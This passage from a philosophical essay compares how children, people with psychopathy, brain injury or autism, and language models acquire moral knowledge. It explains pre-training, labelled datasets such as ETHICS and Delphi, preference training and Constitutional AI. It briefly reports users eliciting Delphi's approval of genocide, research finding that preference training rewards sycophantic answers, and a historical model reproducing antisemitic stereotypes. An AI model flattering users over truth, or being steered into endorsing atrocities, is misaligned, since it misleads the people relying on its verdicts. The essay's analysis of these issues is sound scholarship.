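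The evidence for such a general conclusion comes from comparing eight people with six others. The researchers also found that people injured earlier gave more selfish answers, with the most selfish coming from those injured before the age of five. That fits the explanation, but dividing eight people by age leaves only a handful in each group. The nine people with early damage elsewhere are more useful, because their results make it less likely that a serious childhood injury of any kind would have had the same effect.

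### Psychopathy

Psychologists usually diagnose psychopathy with Robert Hare's checklist of twenty traits, including lack of remorse, shallow emotions, manipulativeness and impulsive behaviour. The checklist does not assess intelligence. People with psychopathy can reason well but care little about their victims, so philosophers have often asked whether they really know that what they do is wrong.

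In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), James Blair used the moral/conventional task to compare ten psychopathic offenders with ten other offenders in high-security hospitals in England. The psychopathic offenders failed to distinguish moral from conventional offences, saying that both would be wrong even if the authorities permitted them. Blair had expected the opposite error, that they would treat hitting as something an authority could permit. The psychopathic offenders were also less likely than the others to mention the victim's welfare when they explained why an act was wrong.

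The four-year-olds in Yucel's study also mostly refused permission for everything, but Blair recognised that men in a secure hospital have a special reason to do so. A man who hopes for release may want to show that he takes all rules seriously. Blair's results could therefore reflect either a failure to grasp moral wrongness or an attempt to make a good impression.

In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a version of the task in which this strategy would fail. They told the prisoners that half the acts on a list were morally wrong whatever the rules said, and asked them to pick out which, so anyone who condemned every act would get half the answers wrong. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, though IQ and some components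 of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that there isn't enough evidence to say that people with psychopathy can't know what is morally wrong.

This study is larger than Blair's and in one respect better, but it changes what the task measures. An atheist who went to a Catholic school may be able to sort sins into mortal and venial without believing in sin. Likewise, a prisoner could pick out the acts most people consider immoral while thinking that none of them is. The results are good evidence that people with psychopathy can sort acts correctly, but weaker evidence about what they believe.

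Other results suggest that the verdicts of people with psychopathy do differ. According to Ulu, Taber-Thomas and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study of prisoners and found that those with psychopathy were more likely than the others to approve of selfish acts in simple stories. Liane Young and colleagues found in *Psychopathy Increases Perceived Moral Permissibility of Accidents* (2012) that psychopathic offenders also judged accidental harm more leniently than other offenders did. Young's group thought the victim's suffering affected the psychopathic offenders too little for them to feel any need to condemn the accident. Small children, by contrast, tend to judge accidents too harshly.

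Opponents of internalism say that people with psychopathy judge acts wrong and don't care, while internalists answer that anyone who doesn't care can't be making a real moral judgement. In *Psychopathy and Internalism* (2016), Victor Kumar objects that each side uses its own theory to decide what counts as a moral judgement. He proposes treating moral judgement as a natural kind, a category whose typical features scientists can discover, as they did with water. On the account he favours, people who judge an act morally wrong typically think of it as seriously wrong, wrong in other places too, and wrong whatever an authority says. People with psychopathy show this pattern only in part, so he concludes that their capacity for moral judgement is impaired but not absent.

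Psychopaths therefore aren't clear counterexamples to internalism, although Kumar thinks internalism has trouble explaining their deficits. His conclusion fits the mixed results better than either extreme. But it relies on the features that the moral/conventional task measures, and ordinary adults' replies to the story about the whipped sailor suggest that these features don't always occur together. If Aharoni's version of the task is a better guide than Blair's, the impairment may also be milder than Kumar supposes.

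### Autism

Autistic people often have difficulty working out what others think and feel, and philosophers have used this to test theories about empathy. Many autistic people have no intellectual disability, and autism in general is not a moral impairment.

*Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* reports that autistic and non-autistic people have the same basic understanding of right and wrong. According to *Visual Encoding of Social Cues Contributes to Moral Reasoning*, autistic people can also mostly tell moral offences from conventional ones, though in one study they did not distinguish moral offences from breaches of hygiene.

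Autistic people differ from others mainly in how they weigh intentions. In the research that Morales and Rogé summarise, autistic children based blame almost entirely on the amount of damage. Autistic adolescents and adults considered both damage and intention, but gave intention less weight than others did. *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder* similarly finds that autistic people can make basic moral judgements by relying on outcomes and on victims' emotional reactions. They could have judged Mia correctly from either, since Ben lost his truck and cried, but would be more likely to go wrong if she had tripped over it.

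Even this difference may not reflect an inability. Kupfer and colleagues describe research in which autistic participants judged much as others did when the story made the person's intention very obvious. In another study, some autistic participants who understood other people's false beliefs still judged by the outcome, perhaps because they thought people ought to be more careful.

Autistic people may also be less easily distracted by reputation. *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively* describes a study in which young people read about a child's character, what the child did to a parent and how it turned out, and then said which of two children was better or worse. Autistic participants relied more consistently on what the child did, while non-autistic participants also used the child's character. That wasn't a mistake, because character is relevant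 to whether a child is good, but it should be ignored when judging whether a particular act was wrong.

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), Kennett argued against a view inspired by Hume, that people become moral agents through empathy. Psychopathy seems to support the view, because people with psychopathy lack both empathy and moral concern. But many autistic people have trouble with empathy and are still very conscientious. Some describe using observation and reasoning to work out what other people need, because they think it matters. So empathy can't be necessary for moral concern, and people with psychopathy must be missing something else. Kennett thinks they lack a concern to do what one has reason to do, which is closer to Kant's view of morality than to Hume's.

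The word "empathy" covers both working out what someone feels and being moved by it, which weakens Kennett's argument. Autistic people more often have difficulty with the first, and people with psychopathy with the second. Blair (1996) found that autistic children distinguished offences like hitting from offences like talking in class, and Morales and Rogé report his suggestion that such children are sensitive to other people's distress. A defender of Hume can say that this sensitivity makes their moral concern possible. Kennett's argument is therefore strong against anyone who thinks morality requires skill at working out what others feel, but weaker against someone who thinks it requires being moved by suffering. Semler believes that a being with no feelings at all could have moral concepts, but none of these cases could settle whether that is true.

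### Which group has knowledge without grasp?

The table compares the groups. It describes tendencies, mostly in small samples, and people within each group vary a great deal.

| Group | Verdicts | Reasons | Motivation | Use of intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual disability | Close to other adults' on simple stories about blame | Simpler, often about what one gets in return | Concern for others can be intact (Shoemaker) | Present, with somewhat less weight |
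| Alzheimer's disease | Good on questions about moral rules | May be forgotten | Many can still value things (Jaworska) | No clear evidence |
| Frontotemporal dementia | Good on rules; more willing to sacrifice one person for several | No clear evidence | Less empathy | No clear evidence |
| Prefrontal damage in adulthood | Normal on easy cases; more willing to sacrifice one person for several | Knowledge of ordinary rules remains | Much less guilt and empathy; effect on motivation disputed | Weak; outcomes dominate |
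| Prefrontal damage in childhood | More approval of selfish wrongs | Others' welfare counts, but too little | Self-interest weighs heavily | No clear evidence |
| Psychopathy | Can sort moral from conventional offences; more approval of selfish wrongs | Fewer mentions of the victim | Little concern for victims | More lenient about accidents |
| Autism | Mostly like other people's | Often simple in children; some adults reason very explicitly | Often a strong wish to do right (Kennett) | Less weight, especially in children |

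None of these groups clearly has moral knowledge without any grasp of why acts are wrong. Adults with intellectual disability are the best example of a weaker case, moral knowledge that people can explain only in simple terms. Their verdicts depend on intention and the damage done, so many of them probably understand more than their explanations suggest. The adults with prefrontal damage have lost much of the usual feeling about wrongdoing, but they could still explain that abandoning a baby is wrong because the baby will suffer.

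Psychopathy is the most tempting example of the stronger claim. A prisoner might sort every act on Aharoni's list correctly and care nothing for the victims. If he believes that the acts are wrong and would not easily be mistaken about similar ones, he may know that they are wrong while grasping very little of why. But he could give the same answers if he knew only that other people call them wrong. To help tell the difference, researchers could ask him about acts on which he has never heard an opinion, such as stroking one of Zelazo's strange animals that feel pain when stroked. If he could get those right only after someone told him the accepted answer, he would be relying on other people's grasp of wrongness rather than his own.

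## How does learning from recorded judgements differ from a child's moral learning?

A language model learns everything about wrongness from what people have written, labelled or preferred. That makes it look like an extreme version of the prisoner who sorts acts by remembering what other people call wrong, though not every stage of its training consists of copying.

### Predicting the next word

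In the first stage, pre-training, a model learns to predict text. Developers collect a huge number of web pages, books and other writing and split them into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Meta used more than 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3 models in 2024, whereas a child hears perhaps 100 million words by her early teens. At each position in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

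L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the actual token at position t, and p is the probability the model gave it, given the earlier tokens. Suppose a story says that Mia snatched the truck, "which was mean". The word "mean" adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

This training rewards a match with the text, whether or not the text is right. If seven in ten writers call an act wrong and three in ten call it fine, the model gets the lowest loss by giving "wrong" a probability of 0.7, even if the minority is correct. It also has to predict the letters of slave-owners and the excuses of villains in novels, so a pre-trained model's verdict on slavery varies with whose writing the prompt resembles. Still, predicting text well may take more than remembering phrases. Keeping track of who has betrayed whom, and who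 knows about it, helps a model predict how a novel continues after a betrayal.

### Labels: ETHICS and Delphi

In supervised training, developers give the model a description of an act and somebody's verdict on it, which serves as the label. The loss has the same form, −log p(label | description), so training now rewards the model for matching the label.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, 2020) introduced one collection of labels, the ETHICS dataset, which has more than 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, wellbeing and everyday morality. In the everyday part, someone describes what she did, often in a sentence or two, and the label records whether it was clearly wrong. Some longer descriptions came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers left out cases on which people disagreed much, so the dataset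 has many questions like the one about the truck and few about contested topics such as euthanasia.

Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues went further with Delphi, described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). They trained the 11-billion-parameter model on 1.7 million judgements, including some from ETHICS, and let the public question it online. Delphi's answers varied somewhat with context. It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child as wrong. But visitors soon got it to class genocide as okay if it made everybody happy. The researchers had presented Delphi as an experiment, not an adviser. They published a revised account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025.

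Researchers now use ETHICS mainly as a test. Members of the Delphi group later trained a model called Kaleido to list the values, rights and duties that bear on a situation, which comes closer to giving reasons. The situations were ones that visitors had typed into Delphi, but GPT-4 wrote the lists and people checked only a sample, so Kaleido learned largely from another model's imitation of moral thought.

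### Preferences

Most chatbots have got their moral verdicts less from labels like these than from people's preferences between answers. A rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score r that predicts such choices. They usually assume a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

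P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

If answer a scores two points higher than answer b, the formula predicts that raters will prefer it about 88 per cent of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a hundred to both changes nothing. If a rater picks the less callous of two callous answers, the formula captures her preference but not her dislike of both. A small difference is also ambiguous. When raters split 60 to 40, the best-fitting difference is about 0.4, whether they found the answers almost equally good or disagreed passionately.

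In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI did this with a reward model trained on comparisons from about forty contractors. This goes beyond copying, because nobody wrote the answers that get the reward. But the chatbot is rewarded for matching what a rater would choose, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

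### Written principles

Developers can also replace many of the raters with a document. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a list of principles. The model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against one of the principles and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model used a principle to choose between pairs of answers, and its choices replaced human comparisons about harmlessness. OpenAI's *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes training models to recall the company's safety policies and reason about them before answering.

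At this stage, training rewards answers that match the document, as a model interprets it. A model can be rewarded for an answer about a situation nobody has judged, so this stage goes furthest beyond copying verdicts. But someone who reads that she should avoid cruelty still has to recognise it, and so does a model. A model learns to use the word "cruel" mostly in pre-training, so this stage relies on the earlier ones for much of what the model needs to follow the document.

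Developers also use reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, and a model may then find a method that nobody taught it. A computer cannot check whether Mia acted wrongly, so the scores for moral answers ultimately come from people's judgements, or from a model that learned from people's judgements.

### What Nina has besides other people's verdicts

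The University of Kansas' *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it, new philosophy study finds* describes how Oluwaseun Damilola Sanwoolu, a doctoral student in philosophy, compares AI systems to children, who also imitate. Adults teach honesty largely by being honest in front of children, who copy them before they are full moral agents. Sanwoolu thinks AI systems could also behave well by imitation, without being moral agents at all.

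The comparison is partly fair, but Nina can learn from more than other people's judgements. When Mia takes the truck, Nina can hear Ben crying before anyone has offered a verdict. According to Railton's *Moral Learning* (2017), babies of nine or ten months are already beginning to shift their attention from their own distress to the person who is upset. By 12 to 16 months they try to work out what is wrong. Even when they imitate, they take account of how competent or well-meaning a person has seemed.

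Adults correct Nina, much as a model is corrected with labels, but she can argue back. If her mother tells her off for taking a doll, Nina can say that the other girl had finished with it, and her mother may change her mind. Judy Dunn and Penny Munn observed young children's quarrels at home for *Development of Justification in Disputes with Mother and Sibling* (1987) and found that by the age of three the children often gave reasons for their side. A model can't argue with a label, and its loss goes up even if its verdict is better than the label's. A user can argue with a chatbot and get a different answer, but the chatbot's parameters normally stay the same, so the next user will get the old answer unless the company retrains it.

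Nina also has something to lose, because Mia may take a toy from her tomorrow. A rule against snatching therefore protects her as well as restraining her. She can also test rules by acting, for example by snatching a truck to see what happens, or offering a doll in exchange to see whether Ben still cries. During pre-training, a model gets only the stories that people chose to write, and it can't change one detail of an event to find out what would have followed. Some later training lets models act in simulated tasks, but the designers decide what counts as success.

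### Railton's maps

Railton thinks children use this experience to build models of how people behave and of how good or bad events are for those involved. He compares these models to maps, like the one a rat forms of a maze. The rat represents the layout of the maze as well as what is to its own left and right. When it rests, its brain runs through possible routes, including shortcuts it has never taken.

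A child needs a similar map of the people around her. Suppose a new teacher gives favourites extra biscuits, and Nina is one of them. Because favourites change, she will predict the teacher better if she represents the favouritism itself, and not only the extra biscuits she gets. She will also predict Ben better from what he wants than from what she would want in his place. Trying to predict people therefore pushes her towards evaluative representations that don't depend on her own perspective.

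He calls this moral learning because these representations are impartial, general and consistent, don't depend on anybody's authority, and guide thought and action. He thinks science shares these five features, and that morality adds a sixth, a direct concern with harm and benefit. Since most moral theories accept all six, he can describe moral learning without first deciding which theory is true.

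He relies partly on babies' preference for helpful puppets, which the large ManyBabies study did not find. His better evidence comes from children whom Karen Hussar and Paul Harris called independent vegetarians, who refuse to eat meat from about the age of six although their families eat it. They mention the suffering of animals more often than children from vegetarian families do. Imitating their parents would have led them to accept eating meat, although they might have got the idea of refusing it from friends or books.

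Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, also uses polls of his students at the University of Michigan. Like most people, they would divert the runaway trolley but would not push the man off the footbridge. He added two cases without pushing. In the first, you can beckon to a man across the track, so that he steps in front of the trolley and his body stops it. Between 60 and 70 per cent said you shouldn't beckon. In the second, you can wave five people off the track, but a bystander will also see the wave, step the same way and die. Between 70 and 90 per cent said you should wave.

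The students' trust followed the same pattern. Most would trust a roommate less for pushing the man or beckoning to him, but not for diverting the trolley or waving. Railton suggests that people judge such acts partly by simulating them and asking what sort of person would do them. He notes that the polls were informal, and the students may have distrusted the roommate who pushes because they had already judged pushing to be wrong. But their trust wasn't simply a repetition of their verdict, since 25 to 30 per cent thought he should push and only about 5 per cent would trust him more for it. If Railton is right, people reach a verdict on a questionnaire through a longer process, and a model that learns only from the verdict has to infer the earlier steps.

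Learning from experience can also mislead. Every child grows up in one family and one part of society, and Railton thinks this skewed sample explains much prejudice. It would explain why children in a stigmatised group often pick up the prejudice against their own group, which loyalty to that group would not explain. More varied experience can correct the error. Railton thinks attitudes to homosexuality changed quickly because gay people became more open, and others realised they had been living and working with gay people all along.

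### What machines could learn

Railton thinks artificial systems could learn ethics in much the same way. He opposes programming principles into them, because philosophers disagree about the principles and applying any of them takes a lot of understanding that the principles don't contain. He also opposes simply aligning machines with the preferences of the people they meet. Children don't learn that way, since three- and four-year-olds will object to an adult's rule if they think it's harmful or unfair. He would start machines off with curiosity and a readiness to trust and cooperate, which experience could modify. They could watch people for many hours, trying to predict what happens next, and then work alongside them. A self-driving car, for example, might learn when to push forward and when to give way in a crowded car park.

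He doesn't think such a machine would need feelings. It could work out people's goals from their behaviour and give those goals weight for their own sake when comparing possible actions. He compares this to translation. A program needn't feel nostalgic to identify "the snows of yesteryear" as a better translation of Villon's line than "the snows of previous years".

Pre-training is closer to this proposal than programmed principles would be, since it also relies on prediction, though the model learns from reading rather than from taking part. But Railton also wants the learner to give weight to what others want, and prediction alone doesn't ensure that. A confidence trickster needs to understand very well what his victims want, yet he gives it no weight. Railton answers that people who exploit others depend on a cooperative community that they could not have built. That is a good reason for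 a community to value cooperation, but a single machine might still do well by exploiting that community. Preference training can make a model's answers considerate, but it rewards the rater's approval, whether or not Ben gets his truck back.

### The blind woman and the colour detector

Raffaele Rodogno doubts that a machine without feelings could have the concept of wrongness. In *Robots and the Limits of Morality* (2016), a chapter of *Social Robots*, he defends a form of sentimentalism, the view that moral concepts depend on emotions. As Semler reports his argument, nobody can use "morally wrong" correctly unless they have mastered when certain emotions are appropriate.

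Rodogno compares this with the concept of red. A blind woman who uses a device to detect the frequency of the light from anything she touches could sort tomatoes from limes and make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make. But colours are also connected with moods, such as calm, tiredness and happiness, and these connections depend on what the colours look like. He thinks that she can't grasp these connections, and so doesn't fully grasp what "red" means. Someone who has never felt guilt or indignation would have a similar gap in their concept of wrongness.

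Semler replies that this sets the bar for having a concept too high. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, Mary knows all the physical facts about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Philosophers argue about whether she learns anything when she first sees red. Semler thinks they mostly take for granted that she already had the concept of red. This slightly overstates their agreement, because some say that she gains a new concept of red, the one people get by seeing it. But Semler only needs Mary to have had an ordinary concept of red beforehand.

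Semler also thinks the blind woman could learn the missing inferences. Others could tell her that blue makes people calm, or she could guess that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. Semler says we shouldn't assume that a being without emotions would misuse the word "wrong". A philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that functions exactly like a human but has no experiences, would use it as we do.

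Rodogno's condition may also be easier to meet than he intends. Mastering when indignation is appropriate requires knowing which acts deserve it, and a tired judge might know that an insult deserves indignation while feeling nothing. Rodogno would probably say that the judge remembers what indignation is like. But the blind woman in his example plainly knows that the tomato is red, so even if he is right about her concept of red, she has knowledge without full grasp.

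She does have an advantage over a language model, because her device responds to the light. The model is more like a blind man who has learned the colours of things entirely from what sighted people say. He knows that tomatoes are red, but he can't tell the colour of a new car until someone mentions it or gives him a clue.

### Moral zombies

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms can't be moral agents because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. A moral zombie would give to charity, betray its friends and apologise exactly as we do, but without any sympathy or guilt. Véliz thinks we can imagine such a creature, but that it makes no sense to regard it as a moral agent. Suppose a robot offers to carry a woman's shopping. It is only following an instruction. Her aching arms give it no reason to help, because it doesn't want to relieve them and has no idea what aching arms feel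 like. Véliz adds that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons; they can only program it differently.

Her last point fits the programs of 2021 better than current chatbots, which often change their answers when a user gives them an argument. She could reply that the argument is just more input. But then it is harder to distinguish an instruction from a reason, because nobody writes a chatbot an instruction for each case. She therefore needs the claim that a being that has never felt pain can't understand what it means to inflict it.

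Semler disagrees. She divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities and argues that none of them needs consciousness. For example, Aleks can take a short way home that will injure a bystander or a longer way that will hurt nobody. To respond to the moral reason, he has to notice the possible injury, count it against the short way, and be able to change his route because of it. A being without feelings could learn about the injury from a description, and could want people to be unharmed in the sense that this goal guides what it does. Hills's six abilities, such as explaining a verdict and applying the explanation to a new case, don't seem to need feelings either.

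People also understand wrongs they have never experienced. Nobody knows what it is like to be an octopus, but many people understand why it would be wrong to torture one. Véliz accepts that people needn't have felt every kind of pain, but she thinks they need some experience of pleasure and pain. Semler asks why a little experience should help so much. Someone who has been sad for an afternoon doesn't understand depression as a result.

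Véliz can reasonably answer that the afternoon teaches her what it is for anything to feel bad, and that she can build on that. Semler admits that her view is partly speculative, because nothing that exists has moral understanding without consciousness. Neither has shown that the other is wrong. But Véliz's claim is about understanding what pain is. It would be a further step to say that a being without that understanding couldn't know that hurting Ben was wrong.

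In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that AI systems could be moral agents in principle, but that existing ones have no beliefs or other mental states, are not responsive to moral reasons and lack moral understanding.

### A moral Chinese Room

If feeling isn't what separates responding to reasons from understanding them, something else must be, and Semler hints at what in a one-sentence footnote about a moral version of the Chinese Room. In John Searle's original thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for manipulating the characters. People outside wrongly think he understands the language.

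In the moral version, people pass the man descriptions of situations. His rulebook lists which facts count morally and how much, and he gives the right verdicts. Semler says that he responds to moral reasons but lacks moral understanding. He must be able to read the descriptions, since otherwise he would be recognising only shapes, not reasons. So he is a bit like Eleanor with a much longer list. He knows that cruelty counts against an act but doesn't see why it should.

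The man in the room doesn't understand because he can't connect the entries in the rulebook or go beyond them. Lack of experience can't be the reason, since he is conscious and has presumably felt pain. Searle's critics replied that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't, and someone could say the same about the moral room. In either case, one would have to find out how the verdicts are produced, because knowing whether anybody inside has feelings would not settle the question.

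### Knowledge, motivation and responsibility

Having something at stake mostly affects motivation. Nina has her own reasons to care about snatching, while a model has nothing at stake when someone takes Ben's truck. This may be a reason not to put a model in charge of the toys. But a retired judge with no interest in a case can know who was in the wrong, and people often think she is better placed to know than anyone with a stake in it.

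Feeling matters for responsibility too. If the purpose of blame is to make a being feel guilty, it makes little sense to blame one that can't feel guilt. Semler thinks that a being without feelings could still be responsible if it acted for moral reasons. She also argues in her thesis that handing moral decisions to existing AI systems is wrong even when their outputs are accurate, because what should have been somebody's action becomes mere behaviour.

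Human beings also get evidence from their feelings. Ben's crying upsets Nina, and this draws her attention to what Mia has done. If his distress did not affect her, she could still come to know that the act was wrong, but she would need somebody to tell her about the crying, as her uncle needed his friend.

The differences that matter most directly for knowledge are therefore in how each learner can discover mistakes. Suppose the teachers at the nursery think it is fine to take toys from one particular boy. Nina hears them say so, but she also sees him cry, and she can give the toy back and watch him stop. A model trained only on the teachers' labels would have no other evidence to check them against and would be rewarded for agreeing with them. That would make even its correct verdict about Ben unsafe.

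A model that has read widely is better off than that. Slave-owners left letters and Frederick Douglass wrote about what slavery was like for him, so a model that learns to predict both has evidence that the slave-owners' verdicts left out. Later training could reward it for using that evidence or for ignoring it, depending on the raters and the document. The model still can't go and look, so if nobody wrote down that the boy cried, Nina may know something about the nursery that the model couldn't learn from reading.

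## When does imitating human judgement lead to true verdicts?

If the teachers at Nina's nursery are wrong about one boy but right about the other children, a model that copies them perfectly will be wrong about him every time and right about the others. How often a model's verdicts are true therefore depends on how often the teachers are right and on the model's fidelity, meaning how often it gives the verdict they would give.

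### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose people are right about yes-or-no moral questions with probability p, and a model matches their verdict with probability q, whether or not they are right. The model can be right by matching people when they are right, which has probability pq. It can also be right by failing to match them when they are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − q), since with only two answers any departure from the wrong one is correct. Adding these gives:

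P(model is right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If people are right 90 per cent of the time and the model matches them 95 per cent of the time, the model's accuracy is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86, slightly lower than theirs. If people are right only 40 per cent of the time, its accuracy is 0.38 + 0.03 = 0.41. Matching them every time would then lower its accuracy to 0.40, because it would no longer sometimes be right by failing to match a mistaken judgement.

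Rewriting the formula as (1 − p) + q(2p − 1) shows how better copying changes the model's accuracy. When people are right 90 per cent of the time, each extra percentage point of fidelity raises accuracy by 0.8 of a point. When they are right 40 per cent of the time, it lowers accuracy by 0.2 of a point. A developer who measures only fidelity can't tell whether increasing it makes the model more or less accurate.

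The formula assumes that the model is equally likely to depart from human verdicts whether they are right or wrong, which may be false. Suppose people are right 90 per cent of the time and the model matches 95 per cent of their verdicts. The model will be right 95 per cent of the time if it departs from them only where they are mistaken, but 85 per cent of the time if it departs only where they are right. If departures are equally likely in both cases, the result is near the bottom of this range, because most of the verdicts the model departs from are correct.

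### Many judges

A model usually learns from many people, and a group can be much more accurate than its members. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the mathematics in 1785. If 25 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 85 per cent of the time. On average 15 of them will be right, and a majority needs only 13. But if each has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right only about 15 per cent of the time.

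Training can have a similar effect. A pre-trained model's probabilities roughly follow the share of writers who give each verdict, so if its developers set it to always output the most likely verdict, it will give the majority's answer. A model that matched the majority of those 25 judges 95 per cent of the time would be right about 81 per cent of the time, although no judge it learned from was right more than 60 per cent. If it instead picked verdicts at random according to their probabilities, it would do only about as well as a typical judge.

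Real errors aren't independent, however. Suppose the judges have a 70 per cent chance of being right on four-fifths of the questions, but share a prejudice that gives them only a 20 per cent chance on the rest. Each is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. The majority of 25 is now right about 79 per cent of the time, and even a million judges couldn't get above 80 per cent, because the majority would get nearly all the questions affected by the prejudice wrong.

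People share errors because they hear the same sermons, read the same newspapers and profit from the same injustices. Some errors may be common to everybody. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, consider what the worry that evolution has distorted moral judgement means for AI. If evolution has biased everyone's judgement in the same direction, recruiting judges from more countries would not cancel out the bias.

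Consulting several chatbots may not help much either. *Introducing talkie*, which announces a language model trained only on old texts, points out that modern models are closely related because all were trained, directly or indirectly, on the web. Agreement among five chatbots about Mia is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among five strangers who each watched her take the truck.

### A model of a slave-holding society

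Suppose people in a slave-holding town in 1840 are right about 95 per cent of moral questions about free people but only 10 per cent of those about enslaved people. Suppose also that a model copies their judgements perfectly, and that nine in ten of the questions they ask it are about free people. The model will be right 86.5 per cent of the time overall. Somebody who saw only that figure might think it a fairly good moral adviser, though it would be wrong on 90 per cent of questions about enslaved people.

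Better copying would even hide the problem. If the developers raised the model's fidelity from 90 to 100 per cent, its overall accuracy would rise from 79 to 86.5 per cent, but its accuracy about enslaved people would fall from 18 to 10 per cent. So an overall figure for p isn't much use, and we need to know how often people are right about the particular kind of question.

Researchers have built models somewhat like this one. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes language models trained only on Polish texts written before 1918. Given a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia", the smaller model, with 107 million parameters, produced a stock figure of the time, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger model, with 349 million, wrote in the style of a demographer and made up contradictory population figures. Given a neutral opening, the larger model wrote a harmless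 birth notice. With so few samples, and a first prompt that invited the topic, these results show only that a prompt can elicit the prejudice. *Wieszcz-XIX* treats the prejudice as evidence that the models learned the texts faithfully, and argues that suppressing it would make them less useful to historians.

But a model can reflect the texts it learned from without reflecting the society that produced them. The model in *Introducing talkie* learned from 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. According to *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, it may name Herbert Hoover as the current president, or it may name Buchanan and say that Lincoln will probably succeed him, as if the year were about 1860. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), participants question this model and then predict whether it will call each of twelve situations good, bad or neither, and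 why. A participant could predict all its answers correctly and still misjudge what people thought in 1930.

*Chronologic* (2026) warns that modelling a period's texts may not model the minds of the people who wrote them, and that casual users may be misled if they ask a model what the Victorians thought about a social problem. Even all of a period's texts together are a poor guide to what people thought, because many people wrote nothing. In 1860 more than half the population of South Carolina was enslaved, and the law there forbade anyone to teach enslaved people to write. Most South Carolinians may well have thought slavery wrong, but a model that learned from the state's newspapers, sermons and letters would have reproduced the opinion of a minority.

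### Questions nobody has judged

Suppose a model has to say whether it would be wrong to release genetically altered mosquitoes that would wipe out a malaria-carrying species, and nothing in its training data resembles this case. There are no human verdicts on the case yet, so nobody can measure how well the model matches them. Its fidelity to human verdicts on familiar questions may be a bad guide, because different criteria can give the same answers to those questions. One model might have learned to condemn destroying living things on a large scale, and another to condemn making people worse off. Both would condemn massacres and the burning of crops, and might score 95 per cent on every test the developers had, but they could disagree about the mosquitoes.

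If a model's agreement with people dropped to 50 per cent on the new questions, it would be right half the time however accurate the people were. People's first reactions to an unfamiliar question may also be less accurate than their settled views, so the model's agreement with people and the people's accuracy can fall together. Developers can get some warning by leaving a whole subject, such as the treatment of animals, out of the training data and testing the model on it. This would show how far its agreement with people falls on a subject that is new to the model, though not on one that is new to everybody.

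### Knowledge, testimony or luck?

The model of the slave-holding town might output that a farmer was wrong to steal his neighbour's horse. The townspeople are good at judging thefts from one another, and the model copies them closely, so its verdict is probably safe. It might also output that a trader was wrong to sell an enslaved woman's son. That verdict would be correct only by luck, because the model would have miscopied the local opinion. Such cases are covered by the formula's second term. When people are right 40 per cent of the time and fidelity is 95 per cent, these lucky verdicts make up about 3 in 41 of the model's correct verdicts.

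Even the verdict about the horse isn't knowledge if knowledge requires belief and the model has no beliefs. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) report in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have justified beliefs. They adopt a view close to reliabilism, on which a system that reliably tracks the truth can give justified outputs without understanding it. Reliable tracking would help to make the model's verdicts trustworthy, but it wouldn't show that the model believes them, since a thermometer reliably tracks the temperature and has no beliefs.

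Whether a person can gain moral knowledge from the model is a separate question. On the traditional picture of testimony, a speaker passes on knowledge she already has. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey rejects this picture because she thinks we learn from people's words and not from their beliefs, as rodney explains in *sotto voce*. Lackey imagines Bertha, whose brain injury makes her believe every deer she sees is a horse, but who says "deer" anyway. A hiker who hears her can learn that there is a deer nearby, though Bertha doesn't know it. If Lackey is right, a model's lack of beliefs wouldn't by itself prevent its users from learning from it.

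Others think that testimony requires more than reliable words. A speaker at the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group* (2023) called what chatbots produce "fake testimony", since it mimics an intentional act of communication without being one. Sparrow et al. (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that asserting something is an action for which the speaker must be answerable. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does, so nobody can hold it to account for whether its outputs are good reasons for belief. If Nina's uncle repeats what his friend told him and it turns out to be false, he can complain to the friend. On this view, complaining to a chatbot would be pointless.

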